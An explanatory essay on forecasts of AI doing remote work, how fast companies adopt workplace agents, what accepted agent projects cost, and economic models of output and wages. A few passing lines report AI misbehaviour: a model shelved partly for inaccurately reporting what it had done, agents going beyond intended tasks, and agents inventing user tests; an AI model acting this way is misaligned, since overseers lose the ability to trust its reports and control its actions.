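Some forecasts are about economic growth rather than what AI can do. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% a year is 2055 to 2060. That is 10 to 15 years after his date for remote work, though he may also have changed his mind between the two forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, asked economists to assume that by 2030 AI outperforms top people at research, coding and leadership and handles nearly all physical tasks.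 *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that they still projected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050.

The table lists the main forecasts with the event each one refers to.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2023 | AI could do 99% of then-remote jobs | 2027 | None stated |
| Cotra | Nov 2023 | Same | 2036 | None stated |
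| Erdil | Nov 2023 | Same | 2063 | None stated |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | Trends in effective compute continue |
| AI Futures Project | Apr 2025 | A developer sells a cheap remote worker | July 2027 | One scenario, not a median |
| Erdil | Apr 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045; 30% by 2035 | AI revenue growth slows |
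| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes end to end | 2028 | None stated |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Flexible learning after deployment | End of 2028 | AI speeds up AI research |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | Leading AI company could fire its technical staff and slow by less than 25% | 10% by end of 2026 | None stated |
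| Metaculus | Feb 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029; 50% by 2033 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 | None stated |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by end of 2028 | None stated |
| Mertens and colleagues | July 2026 | AI does most text-based tasks acceptably | 88–97% success by 2030 | Recent trends persist |

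Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts. Its best-known AGI question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car, so the Metaculus figure isn't purely about remote work.

Among people who expect something dramatic within ten years, much of the spread in dates comes from forecasting different events. Patel and Kokotajlo sounded far apart, but they gave the same date for taxes and dates four years apart for learning. Kokotajlo and Erdil were answering the same question in 2023, so different events can't explain the 36 years between their forecasts. Erdil's newer date is for a harder milestone, since AI revenue equal to the world's remote wages would require companies to have bought the AI. He has therefore moved further towards the others than the change from 2063 to 2045 suggests.

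Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at about the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked people who had published at least two precise forecasts with similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and many moved them later during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Forecasts that agree may therefore be reactions to the same new model.

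### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. For most of the year this looked wrong. Wiblin recalls that in October people still found agents too unreliable to use, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them slop. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which could finish substantial programming projects without constant supervision.

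Altman's prediction came true for programmers at the very end of 2025. In 2026, Claude Cowork brought agents to millions of other people, but mostly as tools that an employee directs. Few agents have jobs of their own, and the trials that gave them one went badly. After one trial, Anthropic said it wouldn't hire the agent that had run its shop.

Cotra's record shows the same split between programming and other work. She had expected agents that could book flights and shop for simple goods to arrive before agents that could do hour-long coding tasks, but the coding agents came first. She predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

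In January she had also predicted, with about 80% confidence, that by the end of the year an AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests. That meant finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies and ordering enough food within a budget. She gave about a 20% chance to a wedding with 100 guests, which adds negotiations with caterers and photographers. She reviewed these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and found that it was unclear whether an AI could manage the party and that the wedding was clearly out of reach. She blamed agents' unreliability and poor judgment. Overall, her milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics roughly on schedule.

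Forecasters have tended to be too cautious about work that a program can check and too hopeful about errands that involve other people. The furniture shop's office work is more like organising a wedding than proving a theorem, so forecasts of drop-in workers that start from coding benchmarks could also be too hopeful.

Revenue, by contrast, exceeded Cotra's forecast. Companies were willing to pay a great deal for agents even though the agents still couldn't plan a party. She had predicted revenue of about $17 billion in 2025, a little over half the actual figure.

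Anthropic made the boldest prediction still open, that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and have all the interfaces available to a person working virtually. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. With only months left, even 6% looks too high, because the best agents fully complete around a third of the tasks on *OSWorld 2.0*.

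The deadline for Aschenbrenner's claim is a year later. In June 2026, Edison's scorecard rated AGI by 2027 "open" because agents were strong at coding but hadn't been shown to do research from start to finish. Edison also set a "drop-in coworker" test for the end of 2026, which requires models to complete most representative entry-level office tasks without a person cleaning up afterwards. No benchmark samples exactly those tasks, but the results on *OSWorld 2.0* and at Epoch AI's office suggest that models will fail the test.

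Aschenbrenner named three missing ingredients in 2024, and developers have largely supplied one, the ability to think for much longer about a task. Computer use, which he thought might be the easiest, has been slow to develop. Onboarding still depends on searches and notes. Agents could quite possibly fill some remote jobs by the end of 2027, especially in programming. To fill most of them, agents would have to improve at dealing with colleagues and learning a company's habits about as fast as they have improved at writing code, which they haven't done so far.

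## Would companies adopt it faster than earlier AI?

Aschenbrenner thought companies would adopt drop-in remote workers unusually fast because they would have to change so little to use them. Kokotajlo expected that replacing workers would take longer than building AI able to do their jobs.

### Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom"

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner distinguishes the drop-in worker from earlier, weaker "intermediate models". An intermediate model can do useful work, but a company first has to change its workflows and build infrastructure around it. At the furniture shop, somebody would have to merge the two customer databases, write down the rule about returned sofas and decide who checks the agent's charts. He calls this tedious work "schlep". A drop-in worker would need much less of it, because the shop could onboard the agent like a new employee.

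He thinks companies may well take longer to do the schlep than developers take to make the remaining improvements. In that case, the drop-in worker would arrive while companies were still getting little value from the earlier models. They would then gain the value of both at about the same time, and economic output from AI would jump. He compares this to a sonic boom, which happens when an aircraft catches up with its own sound waves and a listener hears them all at once.

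Companies that see the drop-in worker coming could make the jump bigger. Suppose the shop could prepare for an intermediate agent in six months at a cost of €20,000, after which the agent would save it €2,000 a month. If the owner expects a drop-in worker in a year, she would get only six months of savings, or €12,000, so she does better to wait. (If the drop-in worker is then five years late, she has lost a lot of money by waiting.)

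The jump would be smaller if the drop-in worker arrived gradually. A company that gives its agent a mailbox this year and lets it build up notes next year spreads out the integration work and gets some of the benefit at each step. The supply of chips could also limit a jump. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of the institute's research, includes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Even the lower number would be a very large addition to the world's office staff, but developers also need chips to train new models and answer users' ordinary questions.

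### Patel's stronger claim

Patel agrees that a real AI employee would spread quickly, and uses this to argue that we don't have one. In December 2025 he called the common explanation for why AI hasn't changed most companies, that new technology spreads slowly, "cope" for missing capabilities.

Patel borrows an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy almost immediately, without anyone redesigning it for them, and AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thinks AI would have an even easier time because it could read a company's whole Slack history in minutes and pick up what other AI employees had learned. It would also make hiring less risky. Employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive, but a company that has tested one copy of an agent knows what the next copy will be like.

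These are good arguments about ability, but an immigrant can also sign a contract and lose her job, which is part of why the shop lets her agree prices with suppliers. The point about copies also holds only until the developer replaces the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it didn't always report accurately what it had done, so a company can't assume that a new model will report its work as accurately as the one it tested.

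Patel's evidence is the AI laboratories' revenue. He writes that office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, that companies would spend trillions on AI of the same ability, and that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. This exaggerates the gap, since Cotra's figure for the three main American developers that month was $30.5 billion a year, about three orders of magnitude below $30 trillion. The gap has narrowed a great deal since. Patel expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, with much office work still not automated, and Wiblin projects that OpenAI and Anthropic could together pass $200 billion by the end of 2026.

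### Why capable AI might still spread slowly

A company can have good reasons to delay adopting a capable agent. If the agent promises a customer a refund by mistake, the company may have to pay it, and its lawyer will want to know whether the vendor shares the loss. Its IT staff have to decide which accounts an agent can safely have when any incoming email might contain hostile instructions. These questions have become more pressing because, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* points out, all the large developers have had agents go beyond their intended tasks.

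Regulation can delay a product before a company considers it. When OpenAI released its Dots agents in September 2026, individual subscribers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland couldn't use them. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces Dots That Keep Working After You Log Off* (2026) attributes this to local rules. Aschenbrenner himself accepted that regulation or society's choices could easily slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

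Reorganization probably takes longest. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades because their owners had to rethink buildings designed around a single steam engine. Aschenbrenner would reply that companies can use a drop-in worker without reorganizing. But a company that gives an agent the analyst's job and changes nothing else will miss much of the gain. An agent that answers in minutes is most useful if the buyer can change an order the same afternoon, but the shop reviews orders only once a month. Faster competitors may replace companies that don't adapt, but customers, leases and warehouses take years to change hands.

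Amodei takes a position between Patel's and this one. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that models' capabilities were improving fast and that their spread through the economy was also fast but lagged behind. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. At a large company, he said, legal, security and compliance staff have to approve even a tool as easy to install as Claude Code.

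OpenAI has given both kinds of explanation. When it introduced Frontier, a platform for running agents, it wrote that companies are slowed down by how they build and run their agents, and that the obstacle "isn't model intelligence". When it introduced a product called Presence in July 2026, it wrote that the challenge was to make agents reliable enough for high-value work. Reliability depends at least partly on ability, so the second statement is closer to Patel's view. OpenAI made both statements while selling a product meant to solve the problem it described.

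### How to tell the explanations apart

Low adoption alone is consistent with all of these views. Companies where the barriers are already gone help tell them apart. Suppose the furniture shop has signed the contract, completed the security review and given the agent its accounts. If its staff then take work back because the agent's reports are wrong, the agent lacks ability. If agents do well wherever companies let them in, but most companies don't let them in, the barriers are keeping adoption low.

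A new model in an existing product is an even better test, since contracts and permissions stay the same and only the model's ability changes. Programming came close to such a test in late 2025, when many programmers began to depend on agents soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Companies could not have reorganized that quickly, so the main obstacle had been the agents' ability, as Patel would expect. But programmers can often install a tool themselves, and mistakes in code usually show up in tests. An agent for accountants could improve just as much and still spend a year in legal review.

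New companies offer another comparison because they have no old workflows to change. If start-ups could run with agents in place of analysts and office managers while older companies kept hiring people, this would be strong evidence for slow diffusion. HurumoAI, the one trial described so far in which a founder tried this, used models from 2025. Its agents invented user tests, which is a failure of ability.

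### What companies can buy

The products now on sale look a lot like Aschenbrenner's description. Google demonstrated an "AI Teammate" in May 2024, a month before he published his essay. *AI Teammates are coming to your workplace* (Larsen, 2024) describes an agent that a company would give a name, a job and access to its chats and documents. In the demonstration, the agent detected that a team had made conflicting decisions. Google gave no release date.

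More than two years later, on 8 October 2026, Google announced a workplace agent called Gemini. According to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026), Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian wrote that it could fill a specific role, "like an analyst in your finance department". A company can give the agent its own email address, calendar, file storage and entry in the staff directory. Wprost's *Gemini pracuje jak kolega z zespołu. Google pokazuje agenta AI dla firm* adds that company records list the agent's actions under the agent's own name, and that the agent stops when it reaches a spending limit.

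kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-сотрудника* (2026) explains the four kinds of memory that Google advertises. Session memory covers the current task. Semantic memory is a structured store of facts that the agent gathers from documents, people and other agents. Procedural memory holds ways of doing the work, including skills the agent has taught itself, and episodic memory records what it has done before. For the furniture shop, these might hold today's question about repeat orders, the rule about returned sofas, the steps for the monthly report and last month's version of it. Kurian promises that "you never have to re-brief it", but an agent could remember everything it was told and still get no better at working out what the finance director will doubt.

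OpenAI's closest equivalent is Dots. Each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser, and users can reach the same agent through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). It can work with more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has no assigned task, it uses read-only connections to look for useful things to do. Users sort its possible actions into those it can take alone, those that need approval and those it can't take (Digital Trends, 2026, *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act*). A Dot belongs mainly to one person, but OpenAI had already released shared agents for teams in April. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presents them as a way to turn a team's repeatable workflows into something everyone can use.

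Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Cowork, which handles tasks using a person's files and apps. It reached phones and the web in July 2026, according to Collab365's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent for multi-hour projects* (2026).

Prices look very low compared with a salary. Google's business subscriptions started at $21 and $30 per user a month in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google launches Gemini Enterprise as a response to Microsoft Copilot*, though Google didn't give a price for its new agent when announcing it. OpenAI includes one Dot in its more expensive plans. The start-up Cognition charged engineering teams $500 a month for its agent, Devin, when it opened Devin to the public in December 2024.

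But an employer would have to know how much work a subscription covers before comparing its price with a monthly wage. Talking to a Dot doesn't count towards usage limits, but the tasks it runs through OpenAI's other tools do. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for a single freelance project, which would pay for five months of Google's $30-a-month plan.

### What these products have shown they can do

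Having a mailbox and a memory doesn't show that an agent can do a job. Most of the performance evidence comes from tests of the underlying models in other scaffolds. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 tasks that follow professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 56 tasks (45.9%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 53 (43.4%) and GPT-6 Astra passed 52 (42.6%), so the ranking means little. The models behind all three companies' agents failed more than half of the tasks. Snorkel AI ran Astra in Codex and Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, and a product with better access to a company's records might do better or worse.

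Claude Cowork with Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and newer models have probably improved on that.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early trial of Dots by the journalist Casey Newton. His Dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer about holiday policy and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, looking at city websites and checking budget documents. The form needed scattered information that a new hire would have to spend an hour asking around to collect. Newton was more impressed by his Dot than by other agents he had tried. But the testing was limited, the tasks were small, and Newton could spot a mistake at once.

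### How people use AI at work

In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common work tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that for 20% of respondents, AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data (7.1%), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

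AI is replacing some human work, but much less than a fifth of it. A person counts towards the 20% if AI has taken over just one of the ten tasks, however small. Usually AI helps with part of a task and a person does the rest. Only 10% of people who design software said that AI did most or all of that task, and the share was below 7% for every other task.

People reported saving time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, and on 37% of those where it did part. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but they left only 6% completely unchanged, so they were evidently still reading nearly all of them, as people do when they use AI as a tool. An employer hoping to save a salary would need that reading to stop or take very little time.

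The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that the most common uses of AI were searching for information or technical help (37%), writing (32%) and generating ideas (32%). About a third of the workers who used AI said it saved them one or two hours on their tasks.

Counts of companies are harder to interpret. IT Masters Mag's *Google Cloud presenta el nuevo agente Gemini para empresas* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 use Gemini Enterprise, but a company of 100,000 people counts as a user even if only one department has tried it. As for financial benefits, OpenAI's announcement of Frontier describes an energy producer whose agents helped raise output by up to 5%, worth more than a billion dollars in revenue. OpenAI doesn't name the company, and extra revenue isn't the same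 as profit.

The share of companies in Poland using AI agents fell from 65.2% to 30.2% in a survey by the software company SAS and the research firm IDC, as Rzeczpospolita's *Google i Meta pokazały właśnie, jak autonomiczne agenty mogą zmienić obraz* (2026) reports. Use of generative AI in general fell from 87% to 62.3%. IDC thinks companies have become more selective, and the survey links this to the difficulty of seeing why a system reached a result.

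If the drop is real, slow diffusion can't explain it. A company that has already paid for the legal review and the new workflows has no reason to give up an agent that does its job well. Disappointment with the agents or new worries about safety would explain it. But a different sample of companies, or a stricter idea of what counts as an agent, could also produce a drop that large, so one national survey is weak evidence of a real decline.

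### What an accepted project costs

The RLI makes it possible to estimate whether an agent is cheaper than a person for a certain kind of work. Professionals received $144,000 for the 240 projects, an average of $600 per project. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and other models up to $50.

Failed attempts cost money too. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client has to pay for about 6.3 attempts to get one acceptable project, which at $150 each comes to about $950. With Opus 4.8, the client needs 12 attempts at $50, or $600. In general,

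cost per accepted project = (AI cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) / success rate

A client who tries the agent first and hires a freelancer whenever it fails saves money only if this cost is below the freelancer's price. So before the cost of checking the work is included, Opus 4.8 roughly breaks even and Fable 5, the better model, loses money.

The calculation assumes that the agent always spends its whole budget, that a failed attempt is worthless, that the client tries each project once and that the successes are worth the average price. The first two assumptions make agents look worse than they are. The Center for AI Safety chose budgets that most attempts wouldn't exhaust, and a freelancer might be able to finish a nearly acceptable video cheaply. The last assumption makes agents look better than they are if their successes are still mostly cheap projects. The six projects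 that Manus completed in 2025 had cost an average of $287.

Checking adds a cost to every attempt, including the failures. The RLI's evaluators took up to 20 minutes per check. If the client's time is worth $45 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $15. The table shows how this changes the result.

| Case | Success rate | AI cost per attempt | Check | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, full budget | 8.3% | $50 | $15 | $780 |
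| Fable 5, full budget | 15.8% | $150 | $15 | $1,044 |
| Fable 5, half the budget spent | 15.8% | $75 | $15 | $570 |
| Success rate doubles | 31.6% | $150 | $15 | $522 |
| AI price falls 13-fold | 15.8% | $11.54 | $15 | $168 |
| Same, with a one-hour check | 15.8% | $11.54 | $45 | $358 |

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. It measured this in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of designing a bathroom may fall more slowly. If that cost did fall 13-fold a year, checking the design would make up more than half the total cost within a year. A real client could easily need an hour to check it because, unlike the evaluators, they wouldn't have the professional's version to compare it with.

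Most projects also cost less than the average, with a median price of $200. At $165 for an attempt and a check, an agent would have to succeed at least 82.5% of the time to be worth trying on a $200 project. For much of this work, then, cost is enough to explain why companies still hire freelancers, even without legal obstacles to using agents.

For ordinary office writing, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues found success rates of over 70% on text tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which is $67.50 of work at the same hourly rate. Even if an attempt costs $5 and the check $15, an acceptable result costs less than $29 on average. Employees already use AI most for this kind of work. If companies were passing up such savings, Patel's explanation would be hard to defend.

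A client can also choose which jobs to send to an agent. Suppose an agent with a $50 budget succeeds on 60% of logo and sound-editing jobs. If each attempt and check costs $65, an accepted project costs about $108 on average, so the client saves money even on a $200 job. This would affect the freelancers who do that work long before any company had an AI analyst on its staff.

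## What would automating remote work do to output and wages?

If companies everywhere took on drop-in remote workers, the economy would have almost unlimited analysis, design and paperwork, but no more nurses, roofers or delivery drivers than before. Calculations of the effect range from a rise in output of under 20% to an economy 300 times as large. Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another.

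### How much work is remote?

The best-known estimate of how many jobs can be done remotely dates from April 2020, when governments needed to know who could keep working through a lockdown. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O*NET, a US database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. They excluded an occupation if survey answers showed, for example, that its workers are outdoors every day or that operating vehicles is very important to the job. The remaining occupations covered 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages, so those jobs paid about 45% more on average than the rest.

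Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound, because they ignored many things that make working from home difficult but not impossible. They counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which made sense while schools were teaching online. Excluding teachers lowers the estimate by about six percentage points. When the two economists judged each occupation themselves instead of using the surveys, they got 32% of jobs and 42% of wages.

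In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. He found that 34% of the O*NET tasks were remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in 18%.

The 34% and the 37% are close by coincidence. Many jobs mix the two kinds of task. The furniture shop's buyer can negotiate by phone but has to sit on the sofas, so some of her tasks are remote but her job as a whole isn't. The gap between 13% and 37% is harder to explain. Barnett suspects that, because of the pandemic, people counted a job as possible from home if someone could do it tolerably for a few months. Teaching is a good example. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) classifies it as physical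 work and cites evidence that pupils in districts with virtual lessons did significantly worse. One of the two percentages is also a share of occupations, and the other a share of jobs.

The 13% is probably the better guide to how many jobs an AI could take over completely. Barnett's 34% is more useful for estimating the effect on total output, which depends more on how much work is remote, regardless of which jobs it belongs to.

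### Barnett's calculation

Barnett used a standard formula for how two inputs combine to produce output:

Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of in-person work, A is technology, and a is the weight of remote work, which he set at 0.34. The number r determines how well one kind of work can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is high, the furniture shop can close its showroom and sell through an excellent website. If it is low, the shop still needs people to carry sofas upstairs, however many analysts it adds.

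To see what the formula implies, set A, R and N to 1, so that output today is also 1. Then multiply remote work by 1,000 and leave in-person work alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.34/1000 + 0.66) ≈ 1.5

At an elasticity of 1, the formula turns into Y = R^0.34 × N^0.66, so

Y = 1000^0.34 ≈ 10

At an elasticity of 10, r is 0.9 and

Y = (0.34 × 1000^0.9 + 0.66)^(1/0.9) ≈ 171^1.11 ≈ 300

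The table gives output as a multiple of today's for smaller increases too.

| Elasticity | Remote work × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | 130 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | 300 |

With ten times as much remote work, even the lowest and highest elasticities give results within a factor of three of each other. At an elasticity of 0.5, this increase already produces nearly all the possible gain because in-person work limits output, while at higher elasticities most of the gain requires still more remote work.

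The first column may be the relevant one for some time. Barnett's 100- to 1,000-fold increases would require tens of billions of digital workers, and he estimates that running ten billion would take about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support up to 171 million agents. If that many agents worked around the clock at a person's pace, they would do the work of about 700 million people on a 40-hour week. That is roughly 13 times the remote part of the US workforce, if all the agents worked for American companies.

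People who lose remote jobs can also do something else. Barnett assumes that half of them move into in-person work. If remote workers make up 34% of the workforce, half of them is 17%, and in-person work grows from 66% to 83%, or by a factor of 1.26. At an elasticity of 0.5,

Y = 1 / (0.34/1000 + 0.66/1.26) ≈ 1.9

This is roughly the doubling of GDP that Barnett gives as his pessimistic case. Over ten years, that would mean growth of about 7% a year. He thinks a tenfold increase is more likely, which would mean more than 25% a year over a decade, and he doesn't rule out a hundredfold increase.

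### Is the elasticity really that high?

Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to remote work. GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He argues that it would have fallen far more if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes, and that much of the actual decline came from people who stopped working. He fitted his formula to US data since 2008 and got an elasticity of substitution of 12.9, but he says to take that number with "a huge grain of salt".

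But an analyst who takes her laptop home does the same work as before. If her tasks were remote all along, the pandemic only changed where she did them, and it is not evidence of whether her work can replace a roofer's. Barnett accepts that this reading is possible, but replies that remote work must then be a larger part of the economy than it looked, so automating it would still have a very large effect. Kording and Marinescu cite a finding that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic. With a at 0.6 and an elasticity of 0.5, output could rise to 2.5 times its current level, which is a large increase but far below 300 times.

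Critics of Barnett's estimate add that the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the tasks that did not move. His calculation also leaves out government stimulus, which held up output in 2020. Barnett himself points out that GDP may have missed a fall in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

His other evidence is about skilled and unskilled labour, his stand-in for remote and in-person work. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between 1 and 3. The true value may be closer to 4 after allowing for journals' tendency to publish the lower estimates. But skill is a poor guide to whether a job can be done remotely. Dingel and Neiman estimated that people could do 65% of office and administrative support jobs from home, but only 5% of jobs for healthcare practitioners such as surgeons. They also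 warned that jobs people can do at home and jobs they can't are likely to depend on each other.

Barnett based his pessimistic value of 0.5 on food, because no quantity of other goods will feed a starving person. That value may not be a safe minimum. It comes from a study of inflation policy in developing countries, which assumed it more than measured it. Estimates of how easily firms can swap one bought-in input for another are often much lower, some close to zero.

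### An accounting firm and a bricklaying firm

The more basic objection is that the formula in Barnett's model keeps the elasticity the same however much remote work there is. In March 2025, critics used a small example to show that it could start near 10 and then collapse.

The model economy has two firms, an accounting firm that produces 34% of output and a bricklaying firm that produces 66%. Remote work makes up three-quarters of the accounting firm's inputs and a quarter of the bricklaying firm's. Customers switch very readily between the two products (the elasticity of substitution is 44), but each firm can barely replace in-person work with remote work (an elasticity of 0.01).

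The elasticity of the whole economy is a weighted average of those two numbers. At the start, the customers' number has a weight of about 23%, so the average is

0.23 × 44 + 0.77 × 0.01 ≈ 10

An economist who measured this economy today would get Barnett's optimistic value. As remote work becomes cheaper, accounts become cheaper relative to walls, and customers switch from walls to accounts. Once they buy almost nothing but accounts, they have little left to switch from. The weight on 44 shrinks towards zero, the average falls below 1, and output stops growing.

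One can work out roughly where it stops. In-person work starts as 0.34 × 0.25 + 0.66 × 0.75 = 0.58 of all inputs. Even if every bricklayer goes to work for the accounting firm, each unit of accounts still needs 0.25 of in-person work, so output can't exceed

0.58 / 0.25 ≈ 2.3

times its starting level. Barnett's formula, starting from nearly the same elasticity, gives 300.

The example proves that an elasticity measured from small changes can't safely be applied to a thousandfold one, but it can't serve as a forecast, because nobody would accept a set of accounts in place of a wall. It also suggests a better question, which is how much in-person work the most digital industries still need. In another version, the accounting firm needs only 1% in-person work, and output grows about 50 times. Video games might come close to that, but the furniture shop doesn't, because someone has to build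 and deliver the sofas however good its forecasts are.

The critics think the real economy is probably closer to the case in which output soon reaches a limit. In one widely used set of values, the elasticity of substitution is 0.9 between industries for consumers, 0.5 between a firm's own labour and capital and the goods it buys, and 0.001 among those goods. These values are hard to measure, but if they are even roughly right, a shortage of in-person work would quickly limit output.

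### Weak links and long-run growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, go further than Barnett in one respect and ask what would happen if AI did remote work with infinite productivity. They assume that cognitive work receives half of what labour earns, or about a third of GDP. If s is that share and e is the elasticity, and e is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

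This is Barnett's formula with R set to infinity, so Barnett and his opponents largely agree about the mathematics. With s at one-third, output rises to just under 1.2 times its present level at an elasticity of 0.3, 1.5 times at 0.5, and 3.4 times at 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, partly because most studies of how easily machines replace labour find values below 1, and partly because of how spending on computers has changed. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have kept shifting their spending towards it as it got cheaper.

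Computers are probably the best precedent, because no other input has become so cheap so fast. But until recently a computer needed a person to operate it, and a drop-in worker would replace that person. This could greatly raise the elasticity of substitution within office work. As Kording told Penn Today, though, "we kind of need actual stuff," and a drop-in worker would do less to raise the elasticity between office work and physical work such as bricklaying, which is the one in dispute.

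The gains described so far are one-off. Barnett argues that even his optimistic case is conservative, because it leaves out invention. If AIs doing research design better robots, in-person work stops being scarce. Jones and Tonetti include this possibility in a second model, in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. Growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060.

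The last few tasks make an enormous difference in this model. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 95% of tasks with infinite productivity multiplies output by 20^(0.3/0.7), or about 3.6, while automating all of them makes growth explode. Jones (2026) also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these weak links, so the large gains will come late.

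Other economists disagree about the timing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The dispute is therefore about how quickly AI that works only through a computer can help automate physical work. The research needed to do this also depends on in-person work, because it requires laboratories for experiments and factories for robots.

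### Who earns what

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) formally defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. If only people can do the task and their number is fixed, its value has to rise as output grows, and their pay should rise with it.

Barnett's formula gives numbers for this if employers pay each kind of worker what one more of them would add to output. As multiples of today's level, the wages are

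in-person wage = (Y / N)^(1/e)

remote wage = (Y / R)^(1/e)

With a thousand times as much remote work and nobody changing jobs, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity | Output | In-person wage | Remote wage | Share of income going to in-person workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 2.3 | close to zero | almost 100% |
| 1 | × 10 | × 10 | 1% of today's | 66% |
| 2 | × 130 | × 11 | 36% of today's | 6% |
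| 10 | × 300 | × 1.8 | 89% of today's | 0.4% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output grows only from 100 units to 151. In-person workers, such as the furniture shop's delivery driver, receive nearly all of it, about 2.3 times the 66 units they received before. The analyst's skills are worth almost nothing, because the economy has far more analysis than it can use.

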